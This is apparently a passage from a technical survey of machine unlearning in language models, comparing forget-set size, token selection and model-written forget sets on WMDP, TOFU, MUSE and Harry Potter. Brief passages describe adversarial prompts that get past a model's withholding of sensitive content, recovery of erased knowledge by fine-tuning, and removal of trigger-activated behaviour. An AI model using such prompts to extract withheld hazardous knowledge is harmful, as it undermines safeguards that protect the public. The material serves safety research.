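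With RMU on biosecurity, the full forget set reduced Zephyr-7B's WMDP accuracy from 64.7% to 30.5%, while random 5% subsets reduced it to 28.0% on average over five draws. MMLU accuracy was 57.5% with the full set and 56.7% with the subsets. With NPO, WMDP accuracy was 25.9% for the full set and 27.5% for the subsets. Subsets also worked about as well as the full set on WMDP's cybersecurity set and both parts of MUSE. Three more elaborate ways of choosing the subset, such as taking the passages the model had memorised best, mostly gave no improvement beyond the variation between random draws.

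Small subsets need more training passes. RMU normally goes through the forget set once, but a 1% subset needed more than 70 passes to match the full set's result. Seventy passes over 1% of the data process 70% as much data as one full pass, so using a small subset saves much more work in collecting documents than in computing.

Erasure with the smaller sets may also be easier to undo by fine-tuning. When Pal and colleagues trained the erased models on ordinary maths problems, biosecurity knowledge returned faster and more fully in those erased with a small subset. This gives anyone releasing a model that others can fine-tune a reason to use more data than they need for good benchmark scores. Adversarial prompts recovered about as much knowledge in both cases, raising WMDP accuracy by 21.8 points after erasure with the full set and 20.7 points after erasure with 5% of it.

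Pal and colleagues suspect that the subsets work because the items in these forget sets are highly correlated, and that the effect might be much weaker if the items were independent. The gradient formula supports this, because if thousands of passages on virology have gradients that point in nearly the same direction, the average over 5% of them points that way too. *GRACE* (Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to select a small set of examples whose combined gradients approximate the desired direction.

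*RapidUn* (2025) provides evidence against shrinking a forget set that is already tiny. It used 10, 20, 40 and 80 forget examples to remove a behaviour that certain triggers set off, and every method worked better with more examples.

### Choosing tokens instead of documents

Pal and colleagues also had a language model extract keywords from their subsets, and erased with the keywords alone. After 300 passes, this achieved most of the forgetting. If a few words account for most of the forgetting, then training a model to forget the surrounding words, such as "that" and "she", may do little except harm. In that case, even a forget set with exactly the right documents is over-broad.

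Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting*, find the relevant tokens by comparing two assistant models. In their usual set-up, one has trained on all the data and the other only on the retain set. A token t_i counts as specific to the forget set if the probabilities the two assistants give it differ by more than a threshold γ:

$$|p_1(t_i\mid t_{<i}) - p_2(t_i\mid t_{<i})| > \gamma$$

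where t_{<i} is the text before the token. In the sentence about the *Vasa* sinking in 1628, only an assistant that has read about the ship would expect "1628", but both would expect "in". The method then applies gradient ascent to each selected token and the two tokens on either side, so that the whole phrase goes, and trains normally on the retain set. The assistants can be very simple. Models that only count short word sequences took up about 20 megabytes and did as well overall as large neural ones.

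Selecting tokens brought a modest benefit. The fairest comparison is with gradient ascent on every token plus the same retain loss. On TOFU, selection raised the score for preferring correct answers on the retain set from 0.39 to 0.44 or 0.48, depending on the assistants, but NPO with a retain loss also reached 0.48 without selecting tokens. On MUSE's news articles, both methods badly damaged the model. The score for retained knowledge fell from 0.55 before erasure to 0.17 with the ordinary method and about 0.20 with the selective one. MMLU accuracy in the same experiment was 26% or 19%, roughly the level of guessing.

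The method also needs one assistant that has seen the relevant data and another that hasn't. TOFU and MUSE make this easy, but a company erasing a real person from a finished model may have no such division of its training data. Later methods use other signals to weight tokens. In *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026) give more weight to tokens where the model's prediction is spread over many possibilities, because they found that informative tokens tend to occur there. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) learns the token weights during erasure, using conflict with the retain set as the criterion, so the retain set helps determine what is forgotten.

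### Whether the results conflict

Most of these findings concern different errors. Masking and paraphrasing change the wording but leave the information. Random subsets omit documents that largely repeat the information in those that remain. In the TOFU experiment by Kim and colleagues, the omitted items were separate facts. An invented author's birthplace does not reveal the title of her second novel, so no remaining item could replace a missing one.

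The tests also differ. WMDP accuracy is an average over a whole field, so it would barely change if a few facts survived. Kim and colleagues tested exactly the facts they had left out. A random subset also includes a few examples from every part of a field, whereas a curator who overlooks a subfield leaves out all of it. The *Vasa* forget set that omits the salvage has this second kind of gap, so the success of random subsets is not evidence that it would work.

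One result seems to contradict Kim and colleagues directly. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *UPCORE*, sorted short factual statements into topics and erased one topic at a time from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. They left 10% of each topic out of the forget set, but the model forgot those facts anyway. With gradient ascent, its score on the omitted facts fell from 1.00 to 0.022 when they were chosen at random, and to 0.053 when they were the ones least like the rest of the topic.

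But the forgetting also spread beyond the topic. Patil and colleagues found that the score on related facts the model was supposed to keep fell from 0.820 to 0.104 with the random omission and 0.190 with the deliberate one, so the omitted facts disappeared as part of severe over-forgetting. Several differences between the experiments could explain why forgetting spread in only one of them. Patil and colleagues left out a tenth of the facts instead of half, their answers were single tokens, and their facts shared a topic instead of a person. The method didn't find the boundary of the concept by itself in either experiment, forgetting only the listed facts in one and neighbouring facts as well in the other.

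Their work also gives a reason to leave some items out of a forget set. The more widely the model's activations varied across the set, the more general damage the erasure did. Dropping the most unusual tenth of the facts left a general usefulness score of 0.350, compared with 0.182 for the complete forget set and 0.433 before erasure. However, these outliers may still be valid erasure requests.

The evidence on never-learned items is harder to reconcile because the studies used different erasure methods. WMDP's thousands of specialised papers must contain much that a 7-billion-parameter model never learned, yet its MMLU score fell by only one point when Pal and colleagues erased with RMU and a retain set. Either RMU with a retain set tolerates unfamiliar material much better than plain gradient ascent does, or MMLU is too broad to detect the damage. Repeating the three-way split of known,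 omitted and never-learned facts with RMU would help to decide between these explanations, but none of these experiments does so.

A forget set can also be incomplete in a way that none of these tests measures. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) is part of the work on "deep unlearning", which counts a fact as erased only if the model can't infer it from the facts it retains. By that standard, a forget set that contains every requested fact may still be too small, because it may also need some of the facts that support them. For a field such as biosecurity, a rough and fairly small forget set can be enough to lower the benchmark score, but for a request about one person, someone has to check whether each fact is in the forget set and whether the model ever learned it.

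## Replacing expert-curated text with text written by another model

If a rough and fairly small forget set is enough for a field such as biosecurity, a language model may be able to write it. Zhu and colleagues tested this with a method whose only input is the name of a domain. They compared its output with human-gathered text in 18 combinations of domain, target model and erasure method. The machine-written text scored higher in nine of them, including all six on Harry Potter but only one of the six on biosecurity.

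### From a name to 20,000 sentences

Zhu and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, to act as a scholar with more than 20 years of experience in the domain and first name ten subdomains. For each subdomain, the model wrote 20 bullet points for a textbook at each of four reader levels (elementary school, high school, undergraduate and PhD), giving 800 bullet points in total. It then wrote five chapters on each bullet point, or 4,000 chapters in all. Zhu and colleagues split the chapters into sentences and kept the 20,000 longest.

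The outline is meant to make the text varied, and in an ablation that removed its steps one by one, greater variety was associated with better forgetting in two of the three domains.

Much of the resulting text looks harmless. One published example from the biosecurity set is about involving indigenous peoples in decisions. Another, apparently for young children, explains that tea is a big part of daily life in many Asian cultures. An example from the cybersecurity set compares computer logs to detailed diaries. At least a quarter of the textbook chapters are for children. Unlike WMDP, the textbook method makes no attempt to separate weapons-related knowledge from general science.

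### The competing forget sets

Zhu and colleagues compared the textbook sets with four "expert-curated" ones: WMDP's biosecurity papers, WMDP's cybersecurity passages, the CTFTime write-ups and excerpts from the Harry Potter novels. The label "expert-curated" fits only the biosecurity papers well.

They also built two simpler kinds of automatically generated dataset for comparison. For the keyword sets, GPT-4o-mini named five subdomains and then stated one key fact at a time until it had produced 20,000. The comparison tests whether the outline and chapters are worth the extra work.

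The filtered sets consist of existing documents. GPT-4o-mini read papers and abstracts and judged whether each belonged to a domain. But the domain for the cybersecurity task was "Computer Science", and the biosecurity task used part of the Pile, a large public collection of training text, that Tamirisa and colleagues had selected with the keyword "Biology". Both labels are far broader than the knowledge to be erased, so heavy damage to other knowledge was likely. In one run on Mistral, the filtered biology set cut accuracy on college biology questions from 72.9% to 25.0%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

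The poor results of these sets are therefore weak evidence against filtering in general. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) reports that model-written text produced stronger forgetting than samples from Wikipedia or the Pile, but those samples weren't chosen for a topic either. Filtering can be more precise, as in Bushipaka and colleagues' GRACE, which starts from a few examples of the unwanted behaviour instead of a topic label and selects both the forget set and the retain set from a larger corpus.

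### The utility score

The target models were Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the erasure methods were RMU, representation rerouting and ELM. To compare forget sets with a single number, Zhu and colleagues defined an unlearning utility:

$$U = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,S_f + \tfrac{1}{2}\,S_r$$

S_f is the percentage change in accuracy on the test of the target knowledge. S_r is the average percentage change on three tests of general ability: MMLU, GSM8K (maths problems) and TriviaQA (trivia questions). The score rises when S_f is negative, which indicates forgetting, and falls when S_r is negative, which indicates a loss of general ability.

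Take Mistral with RMU on biosecurity. Accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 0.675 to 0.309 with both the expert set and the textbook set, so

$$S_f = \frac{0.309-0.675}{0.675} = -54.2\%$$

General ability changed by −5.2% with the expert set and −9.43% with the textbook set. The scores are

$$U_{\text{expert}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(54.2) - \tfrac{1}{2}(5.2) = 24.5, \qquad U_{\text{textbook}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(54.2) - \tfrac{1}{2}(9.43) = 22.4$$

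These are the scores as printed, but the paper appears to have swapped the two models' MMLU results in its RMU figures for biosecurity. Swapping them back would shrink this gap to less than one point but leave a gap of more than 12 points for Llama 3.

An unaltered model scores zero. The practical maximum depends on the model's starting accuracy in each domain, because a model that has forgotten everything can still guess a quarter of the answers correctly. Mistral starts at 67.5% on biosecurity, so falling to 25% with no other damage would give it a score of about 31.5. On cybersecurity it starts at 41.5%, and falling to 25% in the same way would give it 19.9. Some forget sets scored slightly higher than that by pushing accuracy below chance, which is hardly better forgetting. A score of 20 is therefore mediocre for biosecurity but about the practical maximum for cybersecurity.

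Equal weighting is also a choice. Someone releasing a model to the public might accept more damage to remove dangerous knowledge, while a company removing a novel might accept almost none.

### How the textbook sets scored

Each cell gives the score for the human-gathered text, then the score for the textbook set. The cybersecurity column uses WMDP's set and leaves out CTFTime.

| Target model and method | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | Harry Potter |
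|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, RMU | 24.5 / 22.4 | 19.7 / 19.5 | 13.6 / 31.6 |
| Mistral, representation rerouting | 29.4 / 21.5 | 2.0 / 20.3 | 31.2 / 32.6 |
| Mistral, ELM | 18.8 / 13.5 | 13.9 / 14.7 | 7.8 / 22.9 |
| Llama 3, RMU | 28.4 / 15.5 | 18.1 / 17.3 | 8.7 / 31.5 |
| Llama 3, representation rerouting | 26.3 / 21.4 | 22.9 / 22.6 | 29.4 / 33.4 |
| Llama 3, ELM | 7.4 / 12.6 | 13.5 / 9.8 | 5.0 / 16.3 |
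| Average | 22.4 / 17.8 | 15.0 / 17.3 | 15.9 / 28.1 |

The claim that the two kinds of text are comparable is weakest for **biosecurity**. The textbook set's worst loss came on Llama 3 with RMU, where the expert set lowered accuracy from 71.0% to 27.8% and the textbook set lowered it only to 49.2%. The textbook set did less general damage in that run. Its only win, on Llama 3 with ELM, reversed when Xu and colleagues retested the sets in 2026. In that test, the textbook set left accuracy at 60.2%, compared with 32.2% for the expert set.

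Part of the expert set's lead may come from the test questions drawing on the same papers. If so, that part would disappear on new questions about the same field.

In **cybersecurity**, the textbook set's higher average depends on a single pairing of method and model. Representation rerouting on Mistral scored 2.0 with WMDP's set and 20.3 with the textbook set, although both sets lowered target accuracy to about the level of guessing. The gap came from maths, where Mistral's GSM8K accuracy fell from 50.2% to 3.7% with WMDP's set but only to 47.7% with the textbook set. The same method caused no such drop on Llama 3 with either set. Without the Mistral result for representation rerouting, the averages are close, at 17.6 for WMDP's set and 16.8 for the textbook set.

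A fourth erasure method, Max Entropy, produced the same split between the domains. In early trials on Mistral, the expert set did better on biosecurity (15.4 to 6.1) and the textbook set did better on cybersecurity (11.0 to 2.7). Zhu and colleagues dropped the method after these trials because the models no longer wrote fluently.

The textbook method gave its best results on Harry Potter, but the printed figures for three of the six pairings of model and erasure method are inconsistent. For Mistral with representation rerouting and Llama 3 with ELM, the paper lists identical test results for the textbook set and the novels, so the different scores reported for them can't both be right. For Mistral with RMU, the paper reports a 37.9% fall in general ability after erasure with the novels, but its individual test results imply a fall of about 3%. If those test results are right, the novels should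 have scored about 30 instead of 13.6, and the textbook set's large advantage nearly disappears.

The textbook set won the other three pairings, by 4, 15 and 23 points. In the pairing with the largest gap, Llama 3 with RMU, using the novels cut accuracy on GSM8K from 75.3% to 20.6%. A likely reason is that novels consist mostly of ordinary narrative English, so a model that learns to do badly on them loses more than its knowledge of Harry Potter. A textbook about the wizarding world also directly states the kind of facts that appear in a multiple-choice test. The test doesn't measure whether the model can recite the novels, so these wins have little bearing on copyright.

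The keyword and filtered sets did worse than the textbook sets overall, but not in every case. The keyword sets averaged 8.7 on biosecurity and 14.1 on cybersecurity, and the filtered sets averaged 14.5 and 7.4. With RMU on Mistral, the keyword set got the highest cybersecurity score of any forget set, 22.1, but with RMU on Llama 3, the biosecurity keyword set erased nothing. The textbook sets were more consistent. Their lowest score for hazardous knowledge was 9.8, while WMDP's cybersecurity set, CTFTime, the keyword sets and the filtered sets each fell to 2.0 or below at least once. That consistency alone is a reason to prefer the textbook method when testing several forget sets isn't possible. Two language models used as graders also mostly rated the textbook passages more relevant.

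### Text written by smaller models

GPT-4o-mini is a closed commercial model that its owner can change or withdraw, so Zhu and colleagues had the two target models run the same pipeline. They then used representation rerouting to test each model on its own text and on the other's.

| Target model and domain | GPT-4o-mini's text | Mistral's text | Llama 3's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, biosecurity | 21.5 | 29.0 | 12.7 |
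| Llama 3, biosecurity | 21.4 | 18.1 | 12.7 |
| Mistral, Harry Potter | 32.6 | 32.4 | 32.3 |
| Llama 3, Harry Potter | 33.4 | 34.1 | 34.0 |

The choice of which model wrote the text made a large difference for biosecurity but almost none for Harry Potter. The commercial model's biosecurity text wasn't always the best. When Mistral was the target, its own text nearly matched the expert set's score of 29.4. Llama 3 wrote the least effective biosecurity text for both targets, including itself. Before erasure, Llama 3 answered more of the WMDP questions correctly than Mistral did, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain this result. It may have written more cautiously about a hazardous subject, though Zhu and colleagues did not test for this.

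The experiment used only one erasure method and two small models as writers, so it can't separate the effect of a writer's ability from the effect of its style. It does show that a 7-billion-parameter model can write a usable forget set, so cost and lack of access to a commercial model need not be obstacles.

### Whether the method works without experts

Zhu and colleagues conclude that their method removes the reliance on human curation. This is true of the forget text, but their experiments depended on experts in another way. A bad choice of settings for an erasure method, such as the strength of the push on the activations, can leave the knowledge in place or wreck the model. For every pairing, Zhu and colleagues ran a grid search, which tries many combinations of settings. The settings they list for RMU make 72 combinations, including four random draws from the forget set. They ranked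 the results by utility and reported the average of the best three.

Half of that utility is accuracy on the target test, which in biosecurity and cybersecurity was the expert-written WMDP. The final scores are somewhat inflated because they used the same questions as the search, but the comparison between forget sets is still fair because every set got the same treatment. Given only the name of a new hazard, the pipeline will generate 20,000 sentences, but the user can't tell which of the 72 models to keep without test questions. If a language model wrote those too, someone would have to check that they cover the right knowledge.

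The forget sets also affect the outcome less than their size suggests. RMU trained for at most 100 steps on four passages at a time, so no run used more than 400 of the 20,000 passages. Representation rerouting used at most 1,600 and ELM at most 6,400. This fits Pal and colleagues' finding that a small random subset of a forget set can work as well as the whole set. The comparison was therefore between samples of a few hundred or a few thousand passages, and most of the 4,000 chapters may have been unnecessary.

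WMDP's cybersecurity set is also a weak baseline to match. *SHRED* (2026), which introduces an erasure method that needs no retain set, checks how well WMDP's forget text covers the benchmark's own test by searching it for the longer words in each correct answer. At least one such word appeared for 92.9% of the biosecurity questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity ones.

Many of those matches were also accidental. Of five matching cybersecurity questions examined more closely, only one involved related knowledge, a command pattern for a hacking tool. In another, the answer used "address" for the return address in a program's memory, but the forget text used it for the hardware address of a network card. A third matched on "Downloads", which appeared in the forget text only in web links to router software. *SHRED* estimates that a model could learn the answers to 10–15% of the questions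 from the forget set. Five questions are too few for a reliable estimate, but even the upper limit of 46.1% leaves more than half of the test uncovered.

RMU nevertheless brings the score close to guessing with this set. *SHRED* attributes this to damage to the model's reasoning about the whole subject, whatever the forget text contains. Zhu and colleagues' results support that explanation. Llama 3 had almost the same high utility score after representation rerouting with WMDP's cybersecurity set as with the textbook set. In both cases, the model also lost most of its ordinary knowledge of computer security. Its accuracy on MMLU's questions about the subject fell from 77.0% to 22.7% with WMDP's set and to 35.0% with the textbook set. The utility score barely reflects this loss because MMLU averages the subject with dozens of others.

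If any text about computers and attackers will cause this kind of damage, a chapter for schoolchildren can be as effective as a hacker's notes. That would explain how text with so little hazardous detail can lower accuracy on expert questions. It would also explain why the expert set kept its lead in biosecurity, where its text covers far more of the test, though two domains are too few to establish the pattern.

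Zhu and colleagues automated only the forget set. All of these experiments used WikiText as the retain set in every domain, and it does little to protect the knowledge closest to the target, such as ordinary computer security. A better retain set might reduce the damage from every forget set, and might change which forget set performs best.

The size of the target models also limits the conclusion. GPT-4o-mini could probably cover most of the biosecurity knowledge in a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For a leading model, there may be no outside model with more knowledge than the target, and a commercial generator may refuse to write about the most dangerous parts of the subject or cover them vaguely. The textbook would then have the least detail on the material that most needs to be erased. None of the 18 pairings tests this case.

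### Shorter text and narrower requests

Later pipelines give the generator more than a name to work from. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, started from WMDP's questions and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 restate the fact behind each one in simple sentences. They first removed duplicates, questions that test a skill and questions with long answers. They also removed questions that their target model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, answered worse than chance, since there was nothing to erase. This last filter targets never-learned items, the kind that did so much harm in the gradient ascent experiments by Kim and colleagues. The filtering left 144 questions on biology and 203 on cybersecurity.

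GPT-4.1 wrote 20 sentences per question, but Sondej and Yang used only three. Using more made the erasure worse, probably because the first few sentences were the best. They also told GPT-4.1 to add nothing unnecessary. In an earlier corpus of the same kind, a sentence stating the fact often came with another about the need for "careful consideration and oversight". Training a model to forget such a passage also suppresses harmless phrases about caution. Sondej and Yang report that leaving out this padding greatly reduced the damage, but give no figures for the effect.

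Their advice conflicts with the textbook method, which keeps the longest sentences it can find. The two may suit different aims, since short restatements fit a list of known facts, whereas the textbook method has to cover a field whose facts nobody has listed. Neither paper compares them directly, which would require the same erasure method and the same test.

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) again used three paraphrases per question in *RepSelect*, which gave them 567 forget sentences for biology and 894 for cybersecurity. As in the 2025 paper, their retain set was ordinary web text from the same field as the forget set instead of WikiText. These data suit their study of whether erased knowledge comes back when an attacker retrains the model on related facts. They are less informative about replacing experts, because the generator still needs expert-written questions and answers, the expensive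 part of WMDP. In the 2025 experiments, the forget set also included the facts used in the final test, so a good result shows that the method can remove facts in the forget set, but not whether it would remove the rest of the field.

Generators for smaller targets tend to draw on Wikipedia or the target model. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) compares several. One has GPT-4o write questions and answers from paragraphs of much-viewed Wikipedia pages, then removes near-duplicates. Another, from a benchmark about 200 famous people, uses GPT-4 similarly but adds a filtering model and manual checks. The pipeline in *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) questions the target model about a subject and extracts up to 100 names and concepts from its answers to guide the forget text. Basing the text on source passages makes errors easier to catch, because the facts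 are already written down, but it again depends on a good Wikipedia page.

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) extends this approach to the test. Language models write the data for both erasure and evaluation, and also judge the erased model's answers. Experts no longer need to write the test, but a subject that the writing model overlooks could be missing from both the forget set and the test, and the erased model would pass even if it still knew that subject.

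## Letting the target model write its own forget set

When GPT-4o-mini writes a forget set, it draws on its own knowledge, which may differ from the target model's. The set may then include items the target model never learned. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, using gradient ascent on such items badly damaged the model's other knowledge. The set will also miss facts that the target model learned but GPT-4o-mini did not, and these may survive the erasure. Both errors should be rarer if the target model writes the set itself, although it can still leave facts out or make them up.

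Xu and colleagues put this argument in mathematical form. Let p_f be the distribution of the text that ought to go, q the distribution of a synthetic forget set, and g the average gradient over a distribution. They assume that the gradients for two texts differ by at most L times the distance between the texts. It follows that

$$\lVert g(q)-g(p_f)\rVert \;\le\; L\,W_1(q,p_f)$$

W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the texts in one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other. Synthetic text that closely resembles the real text therefore produces nearly the same gradient. Xu and colleagues argue that the target model's text is closer to p_f than an outside model's because the target model trained on the real data, and they conclude that the gradient from its text is closer too. But they assume the text is closer without proving it. Even if it is, the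 conclusion doesn't follow, because the inequality only gives an upper bound on the error, and a generator with a smaller upper bound can still have a larger error.

Zhu and colleagues ran the cleanest test of this idea by keeping the textbook method and changing only which model wrote the textbook. On biosecurity, Mistral's own textbook worked best for Mistral, but Llama 3's own worked worst for Llama 3. Simply having the target model write the textbook is therefore not a reliable improvement, and most of the work since 2024 has gone into better ways of eliciting the model's knowledge.

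### Descriptions of famous people

In *RWKU*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) set a task that supplies only a person's name and the target model, with no forget set or retain set. They left these out because handing over private or copyrighted text for erasure could leak it again, and because a model may have learned a fact from too many documents for anyone to find them all. Instead, they prompted the original model for descriptions of the person and used those as the forget set.

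They compared this text with passages from the person's Wikipedia page as forget sets, erasing 100 famous people one at a time by gradient ascent without a retain loss. GPT-4 had written the test questions from Wikipedia, and Jin and colleagues kept only those that Llama 3 could answer. They also tested neighbouring facts. For example, a model with Stephen King erased should still be able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film of *The Shining*. The scores below show how much of the correct answer the models reproduced, out of 100.

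| Target model | Forget text | Target facts (lower is better) | Neighbouring facts (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | None | 79.6 | 90.7 |
| | Wikipedia | 41.4 | 68.1 |
| | Its own | 41.9 | 79.0 |
| Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters) | None | 51.8 | 58.3 |
| | Wikipedia | 42.2 | 54.6 |
| | Its own | 21.6 | 50.2 |

Compared with Wikipedia text, the model's own text caused the same amount of forgetting in Llama 3 with less damage, and far more forgetting in Phi-3 with slightly more damage. Jin and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia covers more about each person but includes a lot of irrelevant material, whereas the model's own text is closer to the knowledge stored in the model.

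Familiar wording is another possible explanation. Gradient ascent has the largest gradients on tokens to which the model assigns low probability, and a model's own writing contains few of those. Having the target model paraphrase the Wikipedia passages would separate the two explanations, because it would change the wording but keep the facts. The closest existing evidence comes from experiments on noisy forget sets, where the target model rewrote the Harry Potter novels and erasure with NPO did more damage using the rewritten text than the original. That counts against the wording explanation, though the method and the material were different.

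The model's own text looked less effective on a membership inference test, which uses a model's prediction error to guess whether it trained on a passage. Erasure with Wikipedia text raised Llama 3's error on passages about the target from 226.7 to 1,640.9, while erasure with the model's own text raised it only to 258.6. Some of the larger rise was general damage, since erasure with Wikipedia text also raised the error on unrelated passages from 230.4 to 766.2. Still, after training on its own descriptions of a person, the model could no longer answer many questions about them but predicted text about them nearly as well as before.

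### Searching for better instructions

A fixed prompt may bring out only a narrow part of what a model knows. Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal and Release*, therefore search for good instructions automatically. The target model responds to a batch of inputs under a candidate instruction, and the responses get a score for relevance, τ, and one for diversity, v. The search combines them in a weighted harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low:

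$$\text{Score} = \left(\frac{\alpha}{v}+\frac{1-\alpha}{\tau}\right)^{-1}$$

Relevance comes from a task-specific measure, such as a toxicity rating. Diversity is the Vendi score, which roughly counts how many different texts a collection contains. Two identical texts score 1 and two with nothing in common score 2. A small neural network learns to predict the combined score and guides the choice of the next candidate. At the end of each round, the responses to the best instruction join the forget set. The next round measures diversity against the whole set, so an instruction that produces responses similar to those already in the set should score poorly.

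The search for toxic text produced three instructions that all asked for something toxic and insulting in almost the same words. The main experiments don't compare these with a plain request, so it is unclear whether the search was worth the effort.

The erasure step trains a small add-on module on the forget set, which makes the model better at the unwanted behaviour, and then subtracts the module's changes from the model's parameters. A second module, trained on retain data, is added to repair the damage, and the cycle can repeat. After t rounds the parameters are

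$$\Phi^{(t)} = \Phi_0-\mu_0\,\Delta F_0+\sum_{i=1}^{t}\left(\lambda_i\,\Delta R_i-\mu_i\,\Delta F_i\right)$$

where Φ₀ is the original model, ΔF and ΔR are the changes from the forget and retain modules, and μ and λ set their strength. Xie and colleagues aim for each subtraction to remove at least 90% of the remaining target behaviour, or at least to reduce it by more than it reduces usefulness. Each addition should restore at least 95% of the usefulness the model had at the start of the round.

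They tested three targets in Llama 3: toxic language, the ability to pick out people's names in a text, and the ability to write code. To isolate the effect of the data, they did a single subtraction with each kind of forget set and adjusted its strength until the forgetting was about equal. For toxicity, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) rose from 7.2 to 7.8 with self-written data and to 10.4 with an existing dataset. For names, the average score for recognising other kinds of entity fell from 0.464 to 0.280 with self-written data and to 0.228 with existing data.

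The self-written data did better both times, but for names the retain data mattered much more. After three rounds of the full method, the average score for the other entities was 0.493, higher than before erasure. For code, the choice of data made little difference. Llama 3 solved 69.3% of the programming problems before erasure, 0.3% after the full method with 1,009 self-written programs, and 1.9% after a single subtraction with existing solutions. Its maths score was about 65% after either method.

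These targets are behaviours and skills, and a program can score toxicity or run code to see whether it works. No comparable check exists for whether a text contains what a model knows about the *Vasa*. The target model also wrote only the responses in the self-written data, and the inputs came from other people's datasets.

### BiForget, from seed topics to a finished set

Xu and colleagues published BiForget in July 2026 for erasing whole domains. The target model first lists important concepts, facts, characters or events in the domain. BiForget inserts each of these seeds into templates that ask for an explanation or a short synthesis. The target model answers at several levels of randomness, and BiForget keeps the answers that belong to the domain.

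To decide when to stop, it converts each text x into a list of numbers h(x) that represents its meaning, and computes the average distance between all pairs of the n texts so far:

$$\text{Dist} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\Big(1-\cos\big(h(x_i),h(x_j)\big)\Big)$$

It checks this average at regular intervals and ends the stage when the change since the last check is below 0.001. The rule measures how varied the texts are in meaning, not how many facts they cover. If a set has 1,000 texts and the next batch adds 50, only about 9% of the pairs are new, so the program stops unless the average for those pairs differs from the old average by more than about 0.011. It could therefore stop even if the batch added 50 new facts.

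A second stage collects material that ordinary questions don't bring out. It gathers 1,000 responses to adversarial prompts, designed to get past the model's tendency to withhold sensitive content. It also has the model write question-and-answer pairs and keeps those in which even the least likely tokens have a fairly high probability, a sign of memorisation. It allots another 1,000 samples to this part.

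The adversarial part doesn't necessarily produce knowledge. The published biosecurity example is a villain's speech about taking over the world and contains no real biology. The evidence for the second stage is also weak. Xu and colleagues removed the method's parts one at a time in a gradient ascent experiment on Harry Potter and measured privacy leakage, where zero is ideal. The score was −15.1 with the full method and −24.5 without the second stage, but gradient ascent had reduced the model's usefulness to zero in the full-method run.

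The main erasure results are for Llama 3. OBLIVIATE, an erasure method from the same research group, combines masking with training on a model's earlier outputs. Guessing would score 25% on all three tests.

| Method | Forget set | Biosecurity (lower is better) | Cybersecurity (lower is better) | MMLU (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.09 | 47.21 | 63.77 |
| RMU | WMDP's official set | 28.42 | 26.32 | 59.09 |
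| | Textbook | 32.99 | 27.22 | 45.03 |
| | BiForget | 26.54 | 28.58 | 62.70 |
| ELM | WMDP's official set | 32.21 | 27.13 | 61.63 |
| | Textbook | 60.21 | 45.29 | 60.14 |
| | BiForget | 29.32 | 33.87 | 57.27 |
| OBLIVIATE | WMDP's official set | 32.13 | 25.72 | 61.65 |
| | Textbook | 59.23 | 27.98 | 57.48 |
| | BiForget | 24.43 | 26.52 | 61.02 |

In biosecurity, BiForget's forget set produced the most forgetting with every unlearning method. The model also retained the most general knowledge when this set was used with RMU, but the least when it was used with ELM. In cybersecurity, WMDP's official set produced more forgetting than BiForget's with every method.

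When the erasure method penalized drift from the original model, erasing Harry Potter with the BiForget set did less damage than using the novels or the textbook. The model's usefulness score was about 21 with the BiForget set, compared with 12 to 14 with the novels and 9 with the textbook. A model retrained without the books scored 74.5, so erasure with any of the three sets removed most of the usefulness the model should have kept.

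For requests that list specific statements, BiForget uses a simpler procedure in which the target model rephrases each statement and the rephrased versions are added to the originals in the forget set. On the smallest TOFU task, which erases two authors, adding them raised the forget score from 0.08 to 0.92 with OBLIVIATE, but only from 0.77 to 0.79 with RMU and from 0.27 to 0.33 with NPO. With 20 authors, the gain for OBLIVIATE shrank to 0.01. Rephrasing can protect against erasure that works only for one wording, but it doesn't add facts that the request left out.

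### The conflict over the textbook set

In Zhu and colleagues' biosecurity tests, the textbook beat WMDP's expert set only once, with ELM on Llama 3, where accuracy ended at 45.0% with the textbook and 56.7% with the expert set. Xu and colleagues made the same comparison and got the opposite result. Both studies used the same target model and the same two forget sets, and the starting accuracy was nearly identical, so the test itself is unlikely to explain the difference.

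The choice of settings is a more plausible explanation. Zhu and colleagues tried 36 combinations of settings for ELM, each with 800 training steps, and averaged the results of the three with the highest utility. Xu and colleagues list the same ranges of settings but don't say how many steps they used or how they picked a combination.

The utility formula that Zhu and colleagues used makes the two sets of results easier to compare. Applied to the later results, without the trivia test that Xu and colleagues didn't run, it gives

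$$U_{\text{expert}} = \tfrac12(54.7)-\tfrac12(3.8)\approx 25.5,\qquad U_{\text{textbook}} = \tfrac12(15.3)-\tfrac12(4.9)\approx 5.2$$

The original scores were 7.4 for the expert set and 12.6 for the textbook, so each team got a much better result than the other with one of the two sets. The 5.2 that Xu and colleagues got with the textbook suggests that they didn't find the best settings for it, since the earlier search found better ones.

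The expert set's result is more puzzling, because a search over 36 combinations should have found a run as good as the later one. It may have done so, since the reported 56.7% is an average of three runs and could come from one run at 32% and two at 69%. In that case, ELM barely worked in two of its three best runs. Otherwise, the training must have differed in some way not listed in the settings, such as the number of steps. Xu and colleagues also report a single MMLU score for the two domains, so they may have erased both at once, whereas Zhu and colleagues erased them separately.

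With RMU, the results seem to disagree because the later experiment used stronger unlearning, which lowers both biosecurity accuracy and general ability. After unlearning with the textbook set, biosecurity accuracy was 49.2% and MMLU was near 60% in the earlier experiment, compared with 33.0% and 45.0% in the later one.

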